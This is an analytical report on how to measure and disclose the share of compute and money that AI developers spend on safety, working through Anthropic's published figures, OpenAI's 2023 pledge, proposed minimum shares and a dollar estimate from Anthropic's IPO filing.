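The log entry for an AI agent would also link to any research jobs the agent started. Without that link, nobody could tell from the log what the agent's compute was for.

The company then has to convert the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. Suppose safety jobs use 100 hours on an older chip, and all other jobs use 900 hours on a chip that is 2.5 times as powerful. Safety jobs then account for 10% of the hours but only 4.3% of the computing power (100/2,350). Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

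AI classifiers and human reviewers would share the labelling. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more powerful at all, even if it also makes them safer. They call the remaining research "non-capabilities R&D". This category differs slightly from safety research, since it could include a study of how AI affects employment, which wouldn't make any model safer.

They illustrate the result with an invented disclosure.

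| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

If all the non-capabilities research is for safety, safety research takes 4% of all compute and 5.9% of R&D compute (4/68). Adding the safeguard classifiers raises safety's share of all compute to 8%, or to 8.6% if the total excludes idle chips. The company could publish any of these four figures without changing how it uses its compute.

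Outsiders can estimate some of the compute totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute that five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use for R&D and for inference. Epoch counts the chips each developer uses rather than those it owns, because some developers rent most of their chips. Such estimates could serve as the denominator in calculating safety's share of compute, but the developer's own records are needed to identify which compute went to safety.

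### Most research compute goes to experiments

The final training run that produces a released model takes only a small part of a developer's R&D compute, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest goes to running experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models the developer never releases.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
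|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The OpenAI total is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. To find the cost of the Chinese companies' final training runs, Denain and Wu divided the number of calculations needed to train each model by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price.

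That method leaves wide margins of error. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach between 15% and 35% of their maximum speed during the main stage of training, and that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00, so a run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations could cost between $3.6 million and $17 million. A single video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost was particularly uncertain. Even with these margins, final runs take a minority of R&D compute at all three companies.

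The share of compute spending that goes to safety depends heavily on whether the denominator is all R&D compute or only final training runs. If OpenAI had spent a hypothetical $100 million on safety compute in 2024, that would have been 2% of its R&D compute spending but about 21% of its spending on final runs.

Labelling is also laborious because most compute goes to thousands of smaller jobs rather than a few large runs, and many of those jobs test ideas that could serve several purposes. The safety training of a released model is part of the final run. Even if it took a tenth of that run's compute, it would account for only about 1% of R&D compute at a company that divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024.

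Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not the number of calculations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or wait for results. If safety work consists mostly of experiments, its share of chip-hours will be somewhat higher than its share of calculations.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic reported on 17 September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For AI-driven R&D, the share was about 12%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute.

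Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work. These are all research activities, which is consistent with a total made up of research compute. Classifiers that screen customers' requests probably fall outside both the safety figure and the total, because they run as part of serving customers.

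Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when that compute advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If 6% of R&D compute were mainly for safety, 10% served both aims equally, and 84% were mainly for capability, Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6%. A company that split the joint work evenly would report 11%, and one that counted all of it as safety would report 16%. Outsiders cannot tell how conservative the 6% is without knowing the size of the joint category.

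Dean and Larsen's rule is even stricter. An experiment that greatly improved safety and slightly improved capability would count as capability work under their rule, but could count as safety under Anthropic's. The share could therefore be higher than 6% under a generous standard and lower under a strict one.

The share of compute may also understate safety's share of the research effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. If a tenth of a developer's researchers worked on safety, and each used half as many chips as a colleague elsewhere because the work needed less compute, safety would receive 5.3% of research compute (0.05/0.95).

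A single week is a small sample, especially when a company can easily move chips between uses. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which means chips that serve customers one week can run experiments the next. Suppose safety normally takes 6% of a developer's weekly R&D compute. Before a release, dangerous-capability tests might raise that to 10%. During a large training run, safety teams might have to wait for chips and get only 3%.

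A company that chose which week to report after seeing the numbers could pick a flattering one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a fixed schedule would rule it out. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers the whole period. Continuous coverage would be better than an occasional sample week, because a burst of tests before a release would then count in proportion to its length.

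The July figures are also too old to describe Anthropic's position at the end of 2026. By November the company had delayed a training run and was moving technical staff to safety and security, which probably changed how it used compute. In September it had said that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow frontier development.

When Anthropic published the figures, it was still planning outside checks. It said it would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and that the evaluators would monitor measurements like these. Until they do, the 6% figure depends on Anthropic's own labels.

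### What the 12% means

Press reports disagree about what the 12% figure measures. Soni, Mint, Business Today and Infobae report that 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research accounted for 12% of all R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation, not safety.

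The first reading is more likely to be right. Several outlets reported it within about a day of Anthropic's announcement, while the EconoTimes article appeared more than five weeks later. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Her range fits the first reading, but "monitoring" is much narrower than the alignment, interpretability and evaluation work that Infobae lists.

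The total could depend on whether monitoring is counted as safety work. Anthropic screens every action of its research and engineering agents before it takes effect, and in August it analysed more than a billion of their decisions. This screening needs compute, so if the 6% figure excludes it, a broader count of safety work would give a higher share.

If the first reading is correct, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's R&D compute in that week, ignoring rounding. Safety work took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research and 6% of all R&D compute. If AI-driven research had used more than half of the total, its safety work alone would have exceeded that 6%.

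If AI-driven research used a quarter of R&D compute, its safety work would have taken 3% of R&D compute, half of the 6% that went to safety overall. Safety's share of the remaining research would have been 4% (3/75). Adding the 12% safety share of AI-driven research to the 6% would count that work twice.

The share may be higher in AI-driven research because safety researchers delegate more of their experiments to agents, or because Anthropic finds it easier to label jobs that agents start. It does not necessarily mean that Anthropic favours safety when it assigns work to AI.

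### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. According to Gan, the company pledged in 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in 2023, so later purchases do not add to the pledge. This makes it much smaller than 20% of each year's compute. The pledge could mean a fifth of the 2023 compute in each of the four years, or a fifth of a single year's compute at the 2023 level, spread over the four years. The next table compares the two readings, assuming that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in 2023 and that its total then doubled annually.

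| Year | Total compute | Safety share if 20 units a year | Safety share if 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% |

The growth rate is invented, but faster growth would reduce the later shares further. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving safety a shrinking share of its compute.

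In May 2024, however, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had not fulfilled the commitment. Fortune's sources said the company had declined the safety team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Fortune's questions.

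The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but a source told Fortune that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" when he resigned in May 2024.

Fortune's report is good evidence that the team struggled to get compute, but not of how much it received. The report relied on unnamed sources. Less than a year of the four-year period had passed, so OpenAI could in theory have caught up later. Without a published schedule, outsiders could not tell how far behind the company was. A yearly minimum in GPU-hours would have been much easier to check.

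OpenAI has since put a similar number on monitoring its AI systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company would absorb the cost instead of charging customers. Such a figure measures compute added to other work, not a share of total compute. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of monitored work, it uses 16.7% of the combined 120 units. If OpenAI monitors only some of its jobs, monitoring uses an even smaller share of the company's total compute. The figure is therefore no evidence that OpenAI has fulfilled its 2023 pledge, which was for alignment research.

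After several senior staff left OpenAI, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term, foundational research accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). But foundational research includes work on more powerful models, so his statement does not establish a minimum amount of compute for safety.

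### Proposed minimum shares

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which models a developer may use for research, and cap the risk allowed each month. The minimum for customers provides another use for compute taken from capability research, so a developer can slow that research without leaving chips idle.

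Dean and Larsen illustrate how far such a change might go. In their example without a slowdown, capabilities R&D takes 66% of compute, including the 2% that serves customers but also feeds into training. In their example with a slowdown, capabilities R&D takes 20% and customers receive 51%. Everything else, including safety research, safeguards and idle chips, accounts for 29%, compared with 15% without the slowdown. Dean and Larsen do not recommend these percentages as legal limits.

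IFP, an American think tank, proposes a more conditional approach that would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A developer that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers and building new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. This avoids forcing safety spending on companies whose research is low-risk, but it requires good thresholds, which may be as hard to agree on as a definition of safety.

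Anyone who enforces a minimum has to rely on how the company labels its projects. Dean and Larsen propose that the company describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects in each disclosure, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% did, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would still have to recognise a capabilities project from the company's description.

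An outside auditor would also verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit could confirm a large cut in capabilities research, such as the one from 66% to 20%, but could not reliably confirm a safety minimum of 5%, because the possible error would be larger than the minimum.

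A minimum also requires deciding where the compute will come from. In Gan's model, doubling safety research from 5% of compute, its starting share, to 10% would take either a tenth of the compute used for capability research or a ninth of the compute used to serve customers. Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of its compute, so taking the compute from capability research would slow that research by only about 5%.

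Safety compute can come from customers or from capability research, and which source hurts customers less depends on how much compute they receive after the most dangerous period of development ends. If most of the research compute can then serve customers, they lose a lot from delay, so in Gan's model it is better to take safety compute from them now. If they would receive less than 63.5% of all compute afterwards, it is better to take some from capability research too. These results depend on assumed risks and growth rates, and the threshold moves when Gan changes those assumptions.

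### The shares side by side

The table brings together the numerical shares that companies have published or promised and those that researchers have used as examples.

| Share | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations | AI R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Planned |
| Anthropic, 12% | Safety work within AI-driven R&D, on the likelier reading | Compute for AI-driven R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Planned |
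| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Alignment of superintelligence | Compute secured by the time of the pledge in 2023 | Four years | None; Fortune's sources said OpenAI refused compute requests |
| OpenAI's monitoring cost, 20% | Safety monitoring | Probably the work that OpenAI monitors | No fixed period | None reported |
| Dean and Larsen's example, 4% | Non-capabilities R&D | All compute, including idle chips | Two weeks | Not a measurement |
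| Gan's starting point, 5% | Safety research | All compute | 18 months in the model | Not a measurement |

Anthropic's 6% is a share of its R&D compute, so converting it to a share of all compute requires knowing how much goes to R&D. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier developer, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic's share was also 73%, and all of it was R&D, safety research would have received about 4.4% of the company's total compute in the July week. If R&D took 55%, Gan's starting figure, safety research would have received 3.3%.

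In the doubling example, OpenAI's pledge comes to between 1.3% and 5.3% of all compute over four years. So a promise of 20% and a measurement of 6% could represent about the same share of a company's compute. Both would be far below the third that Bengio and colleagues want. If the same target applied to R&D compute, Anthropic would have needed more than five times as much safety compute that week.

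## A dollar estimate for one developer

Anthropic has published what share of its compute goes to safety, and its IPO prospectus details its costs, so outsiders can convert that share into dollars. The result for the first half of 2026 is roughly $415 million, which excludes several kinds of safety spending.

### What the prospectus discloses

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October 2026. American rules require full-year accounts in such a filing to be audited, but half-year figures can be unaudited. Many entries were blank at first. An amendment on 2 November filled in most of them, including the third-quarter results, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

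The table gives the main figures in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those for the first half of 2026 come mainly from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The third-quarter revenue and loss come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and the compute cost for that quarter comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. The 2026 totals are revenue plus operating loss.

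| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 16.29 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | 8.95 | nearly 10 |
| All other operating costs | 5.32 | 8.03 | about 7.6 |
| Total operating costs | 12.65 | 16.98 | about 17.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.06 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure is useless as a measure of spending because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic recorded the charge because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value with the company.

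Sales, marketing and partnerships made up $3.2 billion of the $8.03 billion in other costs, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Most of that was fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. That leaves about $4.8 billion for everything else, including offices, lawyers and staff outside sales. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety spending other than compute must be part of that $4.8 billion.

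None of these lines is for safety. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research in the draft prospectus, and press coverage of the public version mentions none either. After a close reading of the filing, the blog thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company might want to keep a large safety budget from investors or a small one from everyone. The final version probably has no figure either, but this is not certain because Rijo reports that the November amendment added new text on AI safety.

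### The formula

Without a published figure, safety expenditure has to be built up from its parts:

S = L × w + c × r × K + P

The first term is the cost of safety staff, the second is the cost of compute for safety research, and the third is everything else. All amounts are for January to June 2026.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Safety expenditure | To be calculated |
| L | Full-time safety staff | 119, from Glass.ai's count |
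| w | Cost of one safety employee for six months, including stock-based pay | $500,000, an assumption |
| c | Safety's share of R&D compute | 6%, from Anthropic's July week |
| r | R&D's share of the total compute cost | 66%, estimated from the filing |
| K | Total compute and infrastructure cost | $8.945 billion |
| P | Outside testing, bug bounties, grants, security equipment, safeguards for customers and other items | Unknown, so zero for now |

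K covers more than chips. CNA lists cloud fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's costs, so adding electricity or buildings separately would probably count them twice.

### Compute for safety research

Before the filing, a reasonable guess for r would have been 40% to 70%. With c at 6%, that range implies safety compute of $215 million to $376 million for the half-year.

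Anthropic still does not disclose r. It runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it divides the total between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But the accounts also sort costs by function, which makes an estimate possible. Tom's Hardware's figures lead to one in three steps:

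1. Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is what it costs to serve paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Even if all of that was compute, customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill.
2. Free access to Claude cost at most an estimated $640 million.
3. Subtracting both from $8.95 billion leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

At 66%, the compute term is $356 million (6% of $5.93 billion).

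Tom's Hardware made at least one error elsewhere in the article, putting the rise in sales and marketing costs at 16-fold when the amounts in Hindustan Times imply about 27-fold. This does not affect the compute split, which readers can check by subtraction. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that about 25% of capacity serves paying customers. This is close to the 27% figure, but it may come from the same filing.

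The 66% is a minimum for training, research and internal use together, not for R&D alone. If Anthropic's lawyers and accountants use Claude, the cost of running it for them is part of the $5.93 billion. The share also changes quickly. The same method gives 52% for the first half of 2025 ($1.20 billion of $2.33 billion).

A bigger weakness is that c comes from a single week, 13–20 July, which fell after the half-year had ended. Anthropic presented its measurements as a snapshot. Each percentage point of c adds $59 million to the compute term. If safety's share had averaged 4% from January to June, the compute term would be $237 million, and at 8% it would be $474 million.

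The timing of the spending helps slightly, because most of it fell in the three months closest to the July week. Compute cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). With revenue of $11.6 billion, that comes to about $5.6 billion, or more than 60% of the half-year's compute bill.

Multiplying c by a cost also assumes that safety teams use compute that costs the average amount per unit. Anthropic pays more per unit for short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its capacity. If it uses this more expensive compute mainly for customers, the formula overstates the cost of safety compute.

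### Why the third quarter is no easier

The July week falls in the third quarter, so the calculation could reasonably use that quarter instead. With K at $10 billion and r still at 66%, safety compute would be about $400 million for the three months, more than in the previous six months.

But r had probably changed. Rijo reports $5 billion of short-term compute in the quarter. If all of that short-term compute served customers, R&D compute was at most $5 billion, and 6% of that is $300 million. The quarter matches c better but gives a worse estimate of r, so the first half of 2026 remains the safer period to use.

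The third quarter shows how much the result depends on the company's size. A developer that keeps safety at a constant share of R&D compute will report higher safety spending whenever its compute bill rises, whether it bought more chips or paid more for the same number. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If it recorded all of that as compute expense, and c and r stayed the same, safety compute would reach about $2.8 billion for the year.

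Future values of K may also be harder to compare with this one. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips directly and install them in rented data centres. Only the depreciation on owned chips counts as an expense, so a year of heavy purchases would raise K by much less than the cash Anthropic spent on them.

### Staff

Glass.ai's count of 119 dates from March, in the middle of the half-year. This estimate excludes the staff whom Anthropic moved to safety later in 2026, because their transfers were reported only in November and described as recent.

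The estimate assumes that each safety employee costs $500,000 for six months, or $1 million a year, in pay, stock and overheads. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. At the same rate, they would cost $2.65 billion for six months, a little over half of the $4.8 billion left in the accounts after compute and sales. This rough check suggests that $500,000 is possible, but the actual figure could be considerably higher or lower.

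Safety staff cost about $60 million on these assumptions (119 × $500,000). Adding the $356 million for compute gives roughly $415 million, or 2.4% of Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year.

Compute makes up 86% of that total, but this share may overstate its importance because Anthropic called the count of 119 safety staff materially too low. If there were 600 safety staff, labour would cost $300 million, nearly as much as compute.

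### Costs that remain unknown

Setting P at zero is certainly wrong, because Anthropic pays for safeguards, outside tests and security. The available information is too limited to estimate these costs, but the accounts indicate how much some of them could matter.

| Missing item | Hypothetical amount | Addition to the half-year estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that run while customers use Claude | 1% of the cost of serving them | $24 million |
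| Monitoring of Anthropic's own AI agents, if the 6% leaves it out | 1% of R&D compute | $59 million |
| Part-time safety work by other staff | 1% of the time of 5,200 people | $26 million |
| Outside testers, bug bounties and grants | No basis for an estimate | Unknown |
| Equipment and services that protect model weights | No basis for an estimate | Unknown |

Safeguards could be the largest of these. If classifiers accounted for 10% of the $2.38 billion cost of serving customers, they would add $238 million, more than half of the estimate so far. Part-time work strictly belongs in L, but Glass.ai's count leaves it out.

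Another cost will never appear in P because it is lost income. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Stricter enforcement would put this income at risk.

Adding those billions to safety spending would be a mistake. Some of the violations were of commercial terms and may have been unrelated to safety. Anthropic also told investors that demand exceeds its available compute, so it could probably sell much of the freed capacity to other customers. The cost of enforcement might therefore be a small part of the revenue it blocks.

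### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The results are in millions of dollars, compared with the starting estimate of 415.

| Input | Low value | High value | S at low value | S at high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, safety's share of R&D compute | 3% | 10% | 237 | 653 | 415 |
| L, safety staff | 80 | 600 | 396 | 656 | 260 |
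| P, other costs | 0 | $240 million | 415 | 655 | 240 |
| r, R&D's share of compute cost | 55% | 73% | 355 | 451 | 97 |
| w, cost per head for six months | $250,000 | $900,000 | 386 | 463 | 77 |

These ranges are judgements. The low and high values of c come from the hypothetical quiet and busy weeks in the discussion of Anthropic's July figures. The low value of L assumes that about a third of the people Glass.ai found were not safety employees. The high value of P covers only classifiers, at 10% of the cost of serving customers. For r, 55% allows for about $1 billion of internal use that is not research, and 73% assumes no free access to Claude. The high value of w would use up the entire $4.8 billion if it applied to all 5,300 employees. K has no range because Anthropic reports it.

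The estimate depends most on safety's share of R&D compute, the only input that could lower it by much. A different rule for joint costs could move that share outside the table's range. With the 16% share from the earlier example, where all joint work counts as safety, the total would exceed $1 billion.

The number of staff has the second-largest effect on the total, well ahead of their pay. An outsider who can improve only one part of the labour estimate would therefore gain more from a better headcount than from better salary data. But this depends on L being small. With 600 staff, the same range for w would move the total by $390 million, almost as much as c does in the table.

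S would be about $170 million if every input took its low value and about $1.4 billion if every input took its high value, which are 1% and 8% of Anthropic's operating costs, respectively. Neither extreme is likely, because the errors would all have to be in the same direction, but the range is wide enough that a precise figure such as $415 million should not be trusted much.

Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing c for a whole quarter, the share of compute that served both safety and capability, and the number of safety staff it had on the last day of that quarter. None of these figures would reveal what it pays any individual or supplier.

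### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI has filed for an IPO only confidentially and has put off its listing until next year. However, its audited accounts for 2025 were leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

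That gives a crude value for K of about $17 billion for the year, although OpenAI has other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for more than compute. The value of r is less certain. About a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to running models for users, according to an Epoch AI estimate that dwarkesh cites in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. In the same post, dwarkesh guesses that the share is now at least half. So r could be between 50% and 75%.

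The calculation cannot be completed because OpenAI has not published c, the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety. With the values above, each percentage point of c would represent between $85 million and $128 million a year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% cannot be used for c because it applied to a different total. Using Anthropic's 6% would assume that the two companies give safety the same priority, which is one of the things an estimate should test.

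Even K is hard to estimate for Google DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, also uses its computers for search and for cloud customers. An outsider would first have to work out how much of Alphabet's compute bill was for frontier AI. At Anthropic's assumed cost per head, the earlier, narrow estimate of 30 technical safety staff would give a labour cost of $30 million a year, but there is no published share from which to estimate the compute.

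## Where the wider measures fail at large developers

A wider measure of spending includes safety work that R&D figures leave out, but it creates new problems at a large developer. Such a company trains one model for several purposes, pays for data centers, may belong to a still larger company, and has good reason to care which safety figure it publishes. Better records would solve some of these problems. For the others, the developer can only tell readers how much its figure depends on the rule it chose for counting safety spending.

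### One training run, three safety totals

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on the last stage of training a new model. This stage teaches the model to follow instructions, which customers pay for, and to refuse requests for help with crimes. The developer spends another $50 million on work that serves only safety, and its total costs are $1 billion. Its engineers estimate that this stage would have cost $85 million without any safety aims.

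| Rule for the training run | Amount counted as safety | Total safety spending | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | $100 million | $150 million | 15% |
| Count none of it | $0 | $50 million | 5% |
| Count only the extra cost | $15 million | $65 million | 6.5% |

The developer does the same work in every row. The extra-cost rule depends on the $85 million price of a training run that never took place, although it looks like the fairest of the three.

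The extra-cost rule also starts with the commercial product and adds safety to it, but the order could equally be reversed. If a run that taught the model only to refuse harmful requests would have cost $40 million, safety accounts for $40 million and the commercial aims add $60 million. Separate runs would have cost $125 million ($85 million plus $40 million), so combining them saved $25 million. The two calculations differ only in which purpose gets that saving. An accountant could average them and assign $27.5 million to safety, but that requires estimates for two hypothetical runs. Reporting a range of $15 million to $40 million is more honest.

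The rules that researchers have proposed for AI developers tend to count none of a joint cost as safety spending. Dean and Larsen exclude joint costs because they want to verify that a company has slowed its capabilities research, and a generous definition of safety would let the company hide that research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) have the same aim in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, and consider it much more acceptable to class harmless work as capabilities than to let capabilities work pass as something else.

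Such a definition is useful for limiting capabilities research but measures safety spending badly. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest robust rule would class everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower rule, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, but suggest removing the exemption for "narrow safety activities" if it proves too hard to apply. Much safety research would then count as capabilities work. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, although a team of lawyers and red-teamers can cost more than a large experiment.

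A safety figure based on either definition is therefore a minimum. A developer should list the joint amount separately, as in the safety expenditure account above, publish the total under each rule, and keep the same rules from year to year. Otherwise, the developer in the example could triple its reported safety spending, from $50 million to $150 million, by changing its accounting policy.

### Data centres swamp the total

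Innovation expenditure includes investment in equipment and buildings. At a frontier developer, a single data centre could cost more than all other innovation expenditure combined.

Suppose two developers each have $3.5 billion of innovation expenditure, excluding data centres, of which $150 million goes to safety. One builds a data centre for $10 billion. The other leases similar capacity for $2 billion a year. Both use their capacity only to develop new models.

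| Safety's share of innovation expenditure | Year of construction | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that builds | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| Developer that leases | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The builder seems to care less about safety in the first year and more in the second, although neither company has changed its safety work. This happens because the OECD's rules count the full price of equipment in the year it is bought and don't count depreciation afterwards.

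A data centre that also serves customers causes a further problem, because only the part intended for innovation should count. When the developer orders the chips, it may not know how it will divide them between the two uses, and it can change the division from week to week.

The simplest remedy is to leave fixed investment out of the denominator and charge each job for the chip time it uses. The two developers would then have similar shares if their chips cost about the same per hour. This method omits investment data that an economist might want but that reveals little about safety. Equipment that a company buys mainly for safety, such as a secure cluster for its most sensitive models, can stay in the safety account as a separate item.

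### Ledgers record who was paid

A company's ledger records spending by department and supplier. It can show that the research division paid a cloud provider $400 million in March, but not how much of that went to experiments on deception and how much to experiments on speed. Some safety measures leave even less of a record. If a developer requires two people to approve any access to its model weights, the rule takes a few minutes of many employees' time, which no invoice covers.

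Innovation researchers have the same difficulty. Jensen and Webster (2004), in *Examining Biases in Measures of Firm Innovation*, point out that changes to a company's processes and organisation may raise productivity without appearing in administrative data. They compared common indicators of innovation across 641 companies, using the Melbourne Institute's business surveys as their standard. The indicators had only weak positive correlations with one another. Relative to the survey measures, indicators from accounts and administrative records had biases that varied with a firm's size, its industry and the type of innovation.

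Jensen and Webster measured these biases against a survey they assumed to be the least biased measure available, so an error in the survey would affect all the bias estimates. The weak correlations still suggest that measuring safety by a single indicator is risky. If staff counts, papers and compute are as loosely related as R&D spending and patents, the ranking of developers could depend on which indicator a researcher uses.

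Dutch and British evidence suggests that large firms report R&D better than small ones, since the official figures were nearly complete for large companies and missed mostly small ones. A bias that varies with size therefore does not mean that large firms answer surveys worse. In the Dutch innovation survey, the firms that guessed or gave no answer tended to be weaker innovators. A frontier developer has an accounting department and long experience of reporting R&D.

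But that experience comes from asking about R&D, which has its own line in the accounts. Safety has no such line, and a large company has more departments where safety work can go unrecorded. The founder of a 20-person company may remember who spent last month on a new filter, but nobody at a company of 5,000 could, so the larger company might report its R&D spending precisely and its safety spending poorly.

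Labelling timesheets, purchase orders and computing jobs by purpose would solve much of this problem for future years. For past years, auditors could take a random sample of payments, weighted towards larger payments, and ask the responsible managers what each one was for. If 6% of a sample of 200 payments were for safety, safety's true share of spending would probably be between 3% and 9%. A sample of 2,000 with the same result would narrow that range to between 5% and 7%. The larger sample would take weeks but would not require changing the company's accounting system.

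### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Official surveys and company accounts treat Alphabet, which includes Google DeepMind, as one company. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory that spends $200 million on safety and $10 billion on R&D has a safety share of 2%. If its parent company spends $60 billion on R&D in total, the share measured at the parent level is only 0.3%. Any large parent would have a similar effect, making an independent company look more careful than a laboratory that does the same work inside a conglomerate.

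Outsiders can only roughly separate AI laboratories from their parent companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It concluded only that the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta was probably under half.

The numerator can also omit safety work that a parent company pays for. The parent's central security team may protect the laboratory's model weights along with email and search, and its general moderation staff may investigate people who misuse the chatbot. These costs may not appear in the laboratory's own budget, whereas an independent developer would pay for all of them. Internal prices can distort the comparison too. If the parent charges the laboratory $1 an hour for chips that outside customers rent for $3, the laboratory's safety compute will seem to cost a third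 of what a competitor would pay.

It would be better to draw the boundary around work on the models than around parts of the company. Alphabet, for example, could report the cost of developing, securing and running its Gemini models, whichever part of the company does the work, and charge for the use of chips at a published rate. It would still have to divide the costs of shared teams such as security, but the problem of joint costs would be smaller.

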